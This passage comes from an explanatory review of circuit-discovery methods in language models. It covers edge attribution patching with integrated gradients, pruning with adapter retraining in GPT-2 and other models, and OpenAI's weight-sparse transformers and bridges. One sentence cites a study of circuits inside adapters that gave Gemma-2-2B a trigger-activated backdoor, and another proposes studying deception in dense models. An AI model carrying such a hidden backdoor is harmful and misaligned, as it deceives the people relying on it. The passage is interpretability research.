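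$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of the source $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $x_v$ is the input of the destination $v$. The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss is $\max(0,\,1-z)$ and closing an edge changes $z$ from 2 to 0. The loss rises from 0 to 1, so the edge matters. But the slope at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

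EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the normal one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x_v}$$

$L_k$ is the loss on a blend of the two prompts, with a share $k/m$ of the normal one. In the example, with five points, $z$ is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.4 and the score is 0.8, close to the true change of 1.

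Averaging also allows using the KL divergence from the model's own predictions as the loss. On the normal prompt, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge and plain EAP can't rank them.

On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, EAP-IG found working circuits at sizes where EAP's circuits failed completely. It did less well on the Mary and John sentences, where its circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits based on exact single-edge tests quickly passed 80%.

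Senthil Kumar uses a variant that opens the edges gradually instead of blending the prompts. On a simplified 325-edge graph of GPT-2, its ranking correlated at 0.545 with exact tests of single edges, compared with −0.055 for a random ranking, so it is informative but far from exact.

### Cutting, retraining and undoing

The method starts with every edge open. In each round, it ranks the open edges by EAP-IG and closes the weakest 30%. It then trains the model for up to 500 steps with those edges closed.

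This recovery training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only a low-rank adapter. For each weight matrix $W$ that it modifies, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the adapter can change $W$ in only 16 independent directions. A matrix that feeds one of GPT-2's MLPs has about 2.4 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ together have 61,440. $B$ starts at zero, so the first ranking describes the original model exactly.

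The adapter is trained to match the original model's probability for every possible next token, rather than to produce the right answer. Senthil Kumar chose this target because training on right answers could teach the adapter to solve the task through whichever edges remained, regardless of how the original model behaved. Matching the original's outputs makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

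After the training, the method decides whether to keep the cut. Formally, it looks for

$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\ \|z\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{acc}(z,\theta)\ \ge\ \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta)\ \le\ 1.05$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of open edges, $\theta$ is the adapter and $\rho$ is the retrained model's perplexity on other text divided by the original's. The accuracy condition applies both to the circuit and to the retrained model with all its edges open. If any condition fails, the method restores the last accepted mask and adapter, halves the size of the cut (down to a minimum of 5%) and tries again.

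To be correct on this task, a model only has to score "Mary" higher than "John", so random guessing gets 50% accuracy. GPT-2 gets about 98%, so a five-point drop takes it roughly a tenth of the way to chance.

Ten successful cuts of 30% each reduce 2,041 edges to 58. The median circuit of that size in GPT-2 has 24 heads and 94% accuracy on new test sentences. With frozen weights, EAP-IG needs 256 edges and 61 heads for about the same accuracy.

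### Circuit sizes

At comparable accuracy, the condensed circuits have fewer edges than frozen-weight EAP-IG circuits in 30 of the 32 settings. They are smaller by a factor of 8.1 on average (geometric mean) and 316 at most. The arithmetic mean is 29.6, but it is more sensitive to extreme ratios, and only 17 of the 96 runs reach it.

| Task | Edges kept, smallest and largest model median | Factor vs frozen EAP-IG | Factor vs the same loop with frozen weights |
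|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 4 to 169 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| Agreement | 125 to 1,054 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Induction | 3 to 404 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| Docstring | 3 to 1,877 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The two exceptions are docstrings in Qwen3-0.6B, where condensation kept 1,877 edges and the frozen search kept 798, and agreement in GPT-2, where they kept 453 and 240. On docstrings, accuracy often stayed at 100% until the perplexity limit stopped the pruning, so those sizes partly reflect how much worse the method allowed the model to become on other text. The limit rarely stopped pruning in the Gemma models, because retraining happened to improve their perplexity on the text used for the check. Several Gemma circuits have only three or four edges. Without the two Gemma models, the average factor falls from 8.1 to 5.8.

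EAP-IG may also be a weak baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Senthil Kumar also ran ACDC, but only in the eight settings with the smallest graphs, where it was rarely the best frozen method. The comparison includes no frozen-weight method that learns the whole mask at once, such as Edge Pruning, which found far better circuits than EAP or ACDC in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests. Some of the factor of 8.1 may therefore come from poor frozen searches rather than a limit on how small a frozen circuit can be.

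Circuit size did not grow noticeably with model size. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2, but its condensed circuits are similar in size. It would be encouraging for interpretability if this held for much larger models, but eight models are too few to establish that. The heads and MLPs in a larger model also contain more weights, so a circuit with the same number of edges can involve much more computation.

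### What the retraining costs

The retraining that shrinks the circuits also makes the full models somewhat worse at general language modeling. With every edge open, the retrained models' perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is higher by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst cases. Their accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, drops by 5 to 7 points.

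The perplexity limit did not prevent this because the method checked it on different text, a set of 320 prompts, half of which were docstring code or resembled the indirect-object sentences. If Senthil Kumar had applied the same 5% limit to WikiText-2, more than half of the settings would have exceeded it. Retraining also worsened performance on a closely related task, harder indirect-object prompts, in three of the four model families.

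The median increase is larger than Draye and colleagues' targets allowed, though the two were measured on different text. Condensation also needs a separate adapter for each behaviour, and a run took between 20 minutes and 17.5 hours on one GPU.

### Which steps matter

The most important control is the frozen-weight loop, which ranks, cuts and stops in the same way but skips the retraining. Its circuits were larger than Circuit Condensation's in 29 of the 32 settings, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. Repeating the ranking after every cut helps little without retraining, since the frozen loop's circuits are only slightly smaller than those from one EAP-IG ranking.

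Retraining without pruning doesn't concentrate the behaviour either. Senthil Kumar measured the spread of attribution scores using a participation ratio, which gives the effective number of edges that share them. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2, the ratio was 50.7 before retraining and 50.5 after. Ordinary training can make a circuit sparser, but over a much longer period. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia models involves fewer and fewer neurons after the models have learned the task, levelling off around halfway through training.

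Other controls went straight to the final number of edges in one cut or in five, with up to 2,000 training steps after each cut. These are the median accuracies by the size of the final circuit:

| Route | 16 edges or fewer | 17–200 edges | More than 200 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 96.5% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Five cuts | 45.0% | 78.0% | 97.7% |
| One cut | 2.6% | 53.3% | 82.3% |
| Random edges | 0.1% | 25.0% | 47.9% |

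Five cuts work as well as the full loop for the largest circuits, but the smallest circuits need to be pruned more gradually. Too little training can't explain the whole difference, because the five-cut schedule allowed up to 10,000 steps in total. A likelier explanation is that the adapter can make up for a small cut but not a large one, and that the importance of the remaining edges changes after every round. These results come from one random seed, and the shorter schedules did not have to meet the perplexity limit.

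When the full loop removed edges in random order, the circuits were a median of 50 times larger. On the Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 kept 1,484 edges instead of 58. When the loop started with the most important edges, it could not accept a single cut. Michaud and colleagues found the opposite when they pruned Llama for Python. The narrower task here probably explains much of the difference. Recovery was also weaker, with at most 500 steps per cut and only an adapter to train. The result suggests that, even before retraining, GPT-2 depends on some edges much more than others for the Mary and John task.

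Senthil Kumar tried ordinary fine-tuning by training an adapter on the right answers, then searched the result for circuits with EAP-IG. These circuits were about half the size of those in the unmodified models but 4.7 times larger than the condensed ones. The fine-tuning also raised perplexity on the check prompts by 37%.

In the last of these comparisons, the mask and the adapter trained together under a penalty on the number of open edges, with no separate rounds. This joint training found no circuit that met both the accuracy and perplexity limits in 20 of the 32 settings. It found one in each of the other 12, and five of those were smaller than the loop's. Joint training kept 5 edges for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2, compared with the loop's 58, but it kept 213 for induction in Gemma-3-1B, where the loop kept 3. Most settings had only five trials with different penalties, so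 a wider search might find more small circuits.

A chain with one head for each main stage of Wang and colleagues' algorithm would need four edges: from the embedding to a Duplicate Token Head, then to an S-Inhibition Head, then to a Name Mover, and finally to the logits. Five edges could be enough for a miniature version of the published circuit, or they could form a different shortcut. Senthil Kumar doesn't say which five remain. Either way, the number of edges that the task requires in GPT-2 depends on how one retrains the model and is not fixed at 58.

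### Exact minimality and interacting edges

Some tests that are impossible on a large circuit can be run on a very small one. Proving that no part of a circuit is superfluous requires trying every subset of its edges, and each added edge doubles the number of subsets. A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets, while GPT-2's 58-edge circuit has about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$.

Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in each of the 19 circuits with at most 13 edges. Eleven circuits were minimal: no smaller subset stayed within the accuracy tolerance. Seven others could lose one to three edges and stay within it, and the last needed only 3 of its 12 edges. The reported sizes imply that 17 of the 19 circuits come from the two Gemma models and the other two from Llama 3.2 3B, so the test provides little evidence about the other five models.

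The circuit is also "exactly minimal" only for one set of weights. The subset tests were run by closing edges without further training, so they can't rule out a smaller circuit after more training. Changing the weights can make a large difference, since joint training let GPT-2 do the same task with less than a tenth of the edges.

Testing edges one at a time gives a misleading picture of the larger circuits. In the median run on indirect-object sentences, only 15% of the circuit's edges lowered accuracy by at least five points when closed individually. For docstrings, the figure was 3%. The other edges may still matter in combination, as GPT-2's Name Movers and their backups do.

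To look for such combinations, Senthil Kumar closed every pair of edges in 48 runs and compared each joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. Every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum, and an edge typically interacted with about seven others. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. If closing either of two edges removes 60% of the margin between Mary and John, closing both can't remove 120% when only 100% depends on the circuit. Many interactions may therefore reflect a limited margin rather than a special relationship between two edges. Even so, they mean that a circuit can't be explained by describing each edge separately and adding up the effects.

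### Whether GPT-2 already used the circuit

In the retrained models, the condensed circuits are sufficient and necessary. When Senthil Kumar removed a circuit for the indirect-object task and left every other edge open, median accuracy fell from 99% to 52%. Removing the same number of random edges left median accuracy at 98%. Replacing the heads that feed the output with other heads from the same layers reduced accuracy to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits. But the adapter had trained with exactly those edges open, so these results would be expected whether or not the original model depended on them.

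Several results connect the condensed circuits with the original models. Senthil Kumar ranked the original models' edges by EAP-IG and chose frozen circuits by the usual rule. The median frozen circuit contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, while a random set of the same size contained 8% of them. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because the loop first ranks edges using the original weights and permanently removes the lowest-ranked ones.

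Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2's circuit for naming a capital's country with its circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should give "gems"). The two shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the capital task, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on the category task.

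The condensed circuits also gave the same answer as the original model on a median 96.5% of test examples. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2, the condensed circuit's KL divergence from the original was 0.056, against 0.50 for the larger frozen circuit. This is good evidence that the circuits reproduce the original's behaviour, but recovery training aimed directly at that, and a distilled student can also match its teacher's outputs without sharing any of its parts.

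The condensed circuits also helped predict where the original models would fail. When an example that the original model got right was compared with one it got wrong, the condensed circuit had a smaller margin for the correct answer on the second example 89.4% of the time, versus 64.5% for a frozen circuit with the same number of edges. Condensed circuits did better in 10 of the 11 settings with suitable errors. But these settings cover only agreement and induction, and a frozen circuit at its full size reached a median of 98.1%. Better error prediction is again to be expected from training on the original model's probabilities, which show where it was close to a mistake.

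Seventeen of the 24 heads in GPT-2's condensed circuit also have a role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, including all three Name Movers. The frozen circuit includes 25 of the 26 published heads, but also 36 others. Condensation therefore kept a recognisable part of the published mechanism but omitted nine of its heads, including three of the backup heads and the whole previous-token stage.

Finally, Senthil Kumar copied activations between prompts to test whether the heads still had their published functions. In the algorithm, the S-Inhibition Heads determine which name the Name Movers avoid. Suppose one prompt repeats "John" and another repeats "Mary". Copying the S-Inhibition signal from the second prompt into the first should make the Name Movers avoid Mary, so the answer should change to John.

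| Version of GPT-2 | Answers that changed as the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|
| Condensed circuit | 93.0% |
| Frozen circuit | 73.5% |
| Unmodified model | 64.5% |

This result shows that the retrained heads follow the published algorithm closely, and Senthil Kumar counts it as support for the condensed circuit. But the algorithm describes the retrained model much better than the original GPT-2, which it is meant to explain, so the result is evidence against the circuit as an account of the original model.

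Circuit size could explain part of the gap between the scores, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-2 uses another algorithm. In the full model, edges outside the published routes may still carry information about John after someone replaces the signal on the main route. In the condensed circuit, most of those edges are closed. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit down to the condensed circuit's number of edges, it no longer performed the task in two of the three runs. In the third, it scored 84.5% on the copying test, against 96.5% for the condensed circuit. But if a smaller circuit fits the algorithm better because it lacks the other routes, then the original computation included those routes.

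The participation ratio suggests the same for another model. On the indirect-object task, attribution scores in the original Llama 3.2 1B were spread over the equivalent of 331 edges, while its condensed circuit has 18 edges.

A more direct test would run GPT-2 with its original weights and only the condensed circuit's 58 edges open. If the model could still do the task, it would have contained a sufficient circuit of that size before retraining. Senthil Kumar doesn't report that test. The available evidence suggests that retraining concentrated the task into some of the heads that GPT-2 already used for it, and moved into those heads computation that had been spread across other routes.

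### What 58 edges leave out

The median condensed circuit for the indirect-object task has 38 edges and 28 nodes. As with Edge Pruning, the edge count excludes the computation inside the heads and MLPs that the edges connect, which keep all their weights.

The count doesn't include the adapter either. In GPT-2 the adapter has 2.36 million parameters, 1.9% of the model's total, and modifies matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of every layer. With every edge closed, the retrained model performs at chance, so the adapter can't solve the task without the circuit. It may still perform much of the computation within the circuit. In one run from each of the four model families, the largest individual changes were in the MLPs, which this graph treats as single nodes.

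*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) looked for circuits inside adapters that gave Gemma-2-2B a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger. It found signs of several equivalent circuits for the same backdoor, some of them partly outside the components where training had placed the behaviour.

The closed edges also contribute, because they carry activations from the corrupted prompt. The corrupted sentence about Sally still contains Mary and John in their original positions, so the closed edges can supply both candidate names, and the open edges only have to convey which of them the original sentence repeats. Wang and colleagues set their circuit a harder task. They used averages over unrelated names, so the circuit had to supply the two names as well.

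The corrupted prompts for induction preserve even more of the original prompts. If a prompt repeats the pair A B several times and ends with A, the corrupted version replaces every B with C. In both versions, the word to copy follows an earlier A, so closed edges can carry the information about where to look. The open edges only have to carry B's identity and override the C that comes through the closed ones. Two edges might almost be enough, one from the embedding to an induction head's layer and one from that head to the logits. This would explain how Senthil Kumar found three-edge induction circuits in Gemma-3-1B, when induction normally requires a previous-token head as well.

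The circuits also depend on this replacement. When Senthil Kumar replaced the values on the closed edges with averages instead, docstring circuits with 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and 512 edges in Llama 3.2 3B got no answers right, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 92%. Frozen circuits that closed a similar share of the edges were about as sensitive to this change.

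## OpenAI's transformers trained with mostly zero weights

The group lasso, sparse attention and Circuit Condensation all alter an already trained model, so a small circuit found afterwards may be a product of the alteration. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made their models sparse during the original training, then pruned the finished models without changing the weights. These models have no earlier dense version, so researchers can test directly whether the trained model uses the circuit. The drawback is that the circuits come from unusual models that nobody uses for anything else.

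### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow GPT-2's design and predict Python code. Most have eight layers, a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions (also called channels) and a context of 256 tokens. Two OpenAI models generated the training text, which contains 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would produce clear circuits in small models, but didn't test how much it helped.

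At each training step, the optimiser computes an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero. The method then keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix is allowed two nonzero weights and holds 0.90, 0.02, 0 and 0. If the update changes these to 0.89, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, the method keeps 0.89 and 0.03 and sets 0.01 to zero. A zero weight can therefore become nonzero again if a single update makes its absolute value large enough to be among those kept.

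The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left. Every neuron keeps at least four connections, since one with fewer would probably stop working. Setting the number of connections directly avoids tuning the strength of a penalty, which the group lasso requires.

Sparse connections should discourage a model from spreading a concept over many channels. A neuron in a dense model reads from every channel, so it can detect a concept from any pattern across them. A neuron with a few dozen connections can't do this, so the model performs better when the concept is represented in one place. Gao and colleagues also made the activations somewhat sparse by zeroing all but the largest quarter at various points in each layer. They added one dense part, a table that adjusts the logits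 based only on the latest token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

### Training an on/off switch

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, most of which involve choosing between two continuations, and searched for a circuit for each. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or one residual channel at a point where a block reads from or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. These units are much finer than the heads and MLPs in the GPT-2 circuits.

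Each node has a switch $m_i$, which is the same for every prompt and every token:

$$\tilde a_i = m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the node's activation and $\mu_i$ is its average over the training text. An average over all kinds of code preserves much less information than Wang and colleagues' average over similar sentences did, so the circuit has to compute more of what the task requires.

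The search minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty of $\beta$ for each node that is on. It adjusts each node's $\tau_i$, which stays between −1 and 1. A small change in $\tau_i$ usually doesn't turn the node on or off, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it.

The solution is to use the real switch when computing the model's output but a smooth curve when computing the gradient. The curve is the sigmoid $\sigma(\tau_i/T)$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its slope takes the place of the switch's missing one:

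$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_i} \approx \left[(a_i-\mu_i)\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \tilde a_i} + \beta\right]\cdot\frac{1}{T}\,\sigma(\tau_i/T)\,\big(1-\sigma(\tau_i/T)\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is an attribution score, which estimates how much turning the node on would change the task loss, summed over the tokens. If turning the node on would lower the loss by more than $\beta$, the bracket is negative and gradient descent raises $\tau_i$. Otherwise $\tau_i$ falls, and the node switches off once $\tau_i$ reaches zero. With $T=1$, the slope of the curve is 0.25 at $\tau_i=0$ and about 0.20 at either end of the range, so a node that is off can come back on.

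This gradient is only an approximation, but the search found much smaller circuits than an attribution ranking did at every level of task loss that Gao and colleagues tried. This is probably because the search recomputes the scores as the mask changes, so a node's score can rise when its substitute is turned off.

At the end, the procedure looks for the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits, a step that Gao and colleagues aren't sure is justified. For each model and task, they ran up to 256 searches with different settings, and the early ones generally gave poor results. The reported sizes are therefore the smallest that a large search found, and smaller circuits might exist.

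### Smaller circuits at the same loss

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in dense models with the same loss on general code. For a model of a given size, more zero weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions.

Comparing edge counts favours sparse models because almost every pair of nodes in a dense model has a weight between them, while most pairs in a sparse model don't. In a replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in most sparse models, but questioned whether the models really use those circuits to compute their answers.

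Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit was necessary by ablating it and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the sparse models evidently had no backups as good as the heads that take over when GPT-2's Name Movers are ablated.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiency and necessity don't establish faithfulness. A stricter test would let each ablated node take any value it has on the training text, rather than fixing it at its average. In their early experiments, this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

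### How a sparse model closes a string

The clearest circuit closes quotation marks. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello`, it should predict `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the token's embedding activates one residual channel if the mark is double and another if it is single.
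2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels into two new ones. The first detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the second indicates which kind it is.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 finds the opening mark and copies the information about its kind to the last token.
4. That information raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The head uses the first of the new channels as its key, which lets it find the opening mark, and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the key alone determines where it attends. Suppose the product of query and key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 19 other tokens. The softmax then gives the mark more than 99% of the attention, and the head's output is almost exactly the value stored there, say +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one.

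Gao and colleagues checked the constant query on general code, not just on the task. Replacing the query with a fixed number raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. Across the training text, the channel that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and they say many other nodes are less clean.

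### An error predicted from the bracket circuit

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, `]]`. The circuit detects opening brackets, and attention in layer 2 averages this signal over all the tokens so far. It writes the result to one residual channel, whose activation represents the nesting depth. Attention in layer 4 then reads the depth and writes a signal that favours one closing bracket or two.

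But an average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and so does a nested list with two in 20 tokens. If the model works this way, it should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

The unpruned model did make this mistake, and its errors varied with the activation of the depth channel. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error, using a code comment that made the model close a flat list with two brackets. These are better tests of the circuit than whether it matches the model's answers on the original task, because pruning hadn't selected the circuit for its behaviour on such prompts.

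Dense models with similar abilities also failed on long nested lists, possibly because they average over the tokens too. But they could have failed for other reasons, and the test doesn't show which of their parts are responsible.

The full bracket circuit is larger than the part described so far, which uses six channels, with 283 edges between them and the rest of the network. It also includes another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues could remove these only after rescaling two of the remaining activations by hand. They argue that the omitted parts mostly amplify an existing signal. For example, the attention in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel. Setting its contribution to zero increased the loss on general code by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a multiple of what layer 2 had written increased the loss by only 0.0007.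 The model's weights are public as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so others can check this.

In a third circuit, the model tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string, so it can later choose between `.add` and `+=`. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

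A related task shows why they preferred mean ablation. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name but different types. With resample ablation, the other prompt would still supply the right name, so the parts of the network that copy it would look unnecessary.

### Explaining single weights on all kinds of text

The published circuits are among the clearest parts of these models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that neurons and connections chosen at random are generally much harder to interpret. A node's role in one task may also differ from its role elsewhere.

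Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled nonzero MLP weights at random and looked for a short description of when each one matters on any kind of text. They set each weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions per weight. Each description is a small Python function that is true at some tokens and false at others. One is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

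To score a description $f$, they kept the weight at zero except at the tokens where $f$ is true:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

$CE_0$ is the original model's loss, $CE_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight restored where $f$ is true. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it where $f$ is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 75%. In a second test, they restored the weight only where $f$ is false, which should recover very little. They counted a weight as interpretable if its best description was true at no more than half of all tokens and recovered at least 75% of the loss in the first test and at most 25% in the second. A random description that was true at half the tokens would recover about 50% in both tests.

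They checked the descriptions on text that Gemini had not seen. The strictest version of the check used ten separate samples and required the average score to pass reliably:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, about 1% of weights nonzero | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, about 2% nonzero | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
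| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and both learned from simple stories, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is the best evidence that sparse training caused the difference. The result for OpenAI's model is harder to interpret because it learned Python, while Pythia learned general text. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold or used another language model to write the descriptions. But the percentages changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, so they don't measure a fixed property of the weights.

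The paper's headline range for sparse models is 12–31%. An earlier version of its abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35%, which matches the result of the check on a single sample. By the strictest check, 85–90% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have an explanation if you count the zeros, which do nothing. This is true but not very informative, since it would hold for any network with 99% of its weights at zero, even if nobody understood any of the others.

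The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most check only the current token or its neighbours, so the method would miss a weight whose role depends on meaning or on a longer stretch of text. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing mark while the string is still open. The best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because that token doesn't reveal whether a string is open. Letting the description look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Some of the unexplained weights may therefore have simple roles that these descriptions can't express.

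Single weights can reveal details that a label for a whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model appeared to detect numbers, but the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

To learn something about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected them at each layer with what they call bridges. A bridge has two parts: $f_i$ translates the dense model's residual stream at layer $i$ into the sparse model's, and $g_i$ translates it back. One term in the training loss penalises errors in both directions:

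$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h^d_i),\,h^s_i\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h^s_i),\,h^d_i\big)$$

$h^d_i$ and $h^s_i$ are the two residual streams, and NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size. Two more terms check whether the translations work in practice. In one, the dense model might run its first two layers, the bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The final predictions should match the dense model's. The other term does the same in the opposite direction.

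The experiments used four-layer models. In the first experiment, the researchers pruned the sparse model for the string-closing task and picked a channel in the circuit that indicated the quote type. They gave both models a double-quoted string. Then they calculated how the channel would change if the string were single-quoted, translated that change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of predicting a closing single quote rose steeply.

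The second experiment used lines ending in `while True`, which need a colon next, and lines ending in `return True`, which need a new line. The translated change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

These results show that the dense model's later layers respond to a direction in its activations that corresponds to a readable channel in the sparse model. The dense model may still compute the information with a different circuit, because the sparse model was trained to match the dense model's activations at each layer, and two models can produce the same activations in different ways. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers only two hand-picked channels and one dense model.

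### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models with the same abilities. Part of the reason is that the fastest circuits on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros still take up space in those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the parts of the chip that could skip the zeros. Many neurons also stop working during training, which wastes more computation. Gao and colleagues think that better software and training methods could make sparse models considerably more efficient, but not as efficient as dense ones.

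The other limit is model size. Their main scaling experiments used models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and they report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions is still a challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same limit. Training on more text generally doesn't help either, since it improves predictions but makes circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. They also suggest using bridges to study one important kind of behaviour in a dense model, such as deception, which should take much less compute than covering all of the model's training text.

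### Making a dense model sparse afterwards

Another way to reduce the cost is to start with a dense model's weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $A$ and $B$:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K$$

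Here $h$ is an input that the matrix receives on ordinary text, and $K$ is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. The procedure improves $A$ and $B$ in turn. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and researchers can ablate that unit like a neuron.

In one test, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse versions, leaving about 26.8 million nonzero weights. The small errors in each matrix accumulated, resulting in a loss of 3.90. Further training adjusted the nonzero values without adding connections and lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with about as many nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

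On two tasks, the converted model's circuits were about as small as the sparse model's. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuits barely hurt performance or improved it, while the converted model's circuits passed the necessity test. However, Yan and colleagues trained the sparse model with their own version of OpenAI's method, which left out sparse activations and used much less training text. Only about 68% of the weights in both models were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models.

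The additional training also brings back the problem that OpenAI's approach avoids, because it minimised the loss on general text without requiring the converted GPT-2 to compute its answers in the same way as the original. Replacing a single matrix gives a better guide to the original model, since the rest stays unchanged and the new matrix only has to reproduce the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues did this in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but the resulting circuits cover only the units in the replaced matrix.

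Some behaviours depend on few neurons even in ordinary dense models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons could be used to control subject–verb agreement without additional training. But each of those neurons reads from and writes to every residual channel, so their connections are harder to follow than those in OpenAI's string-closing circuit.

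## Circuits that pruning produces but the model does not use

The pruning of OpenAI's sparse models avoids the problem of retraining because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the search for a mask can create a working circuit by itself. The clearest examples come from networks with untrained weights.

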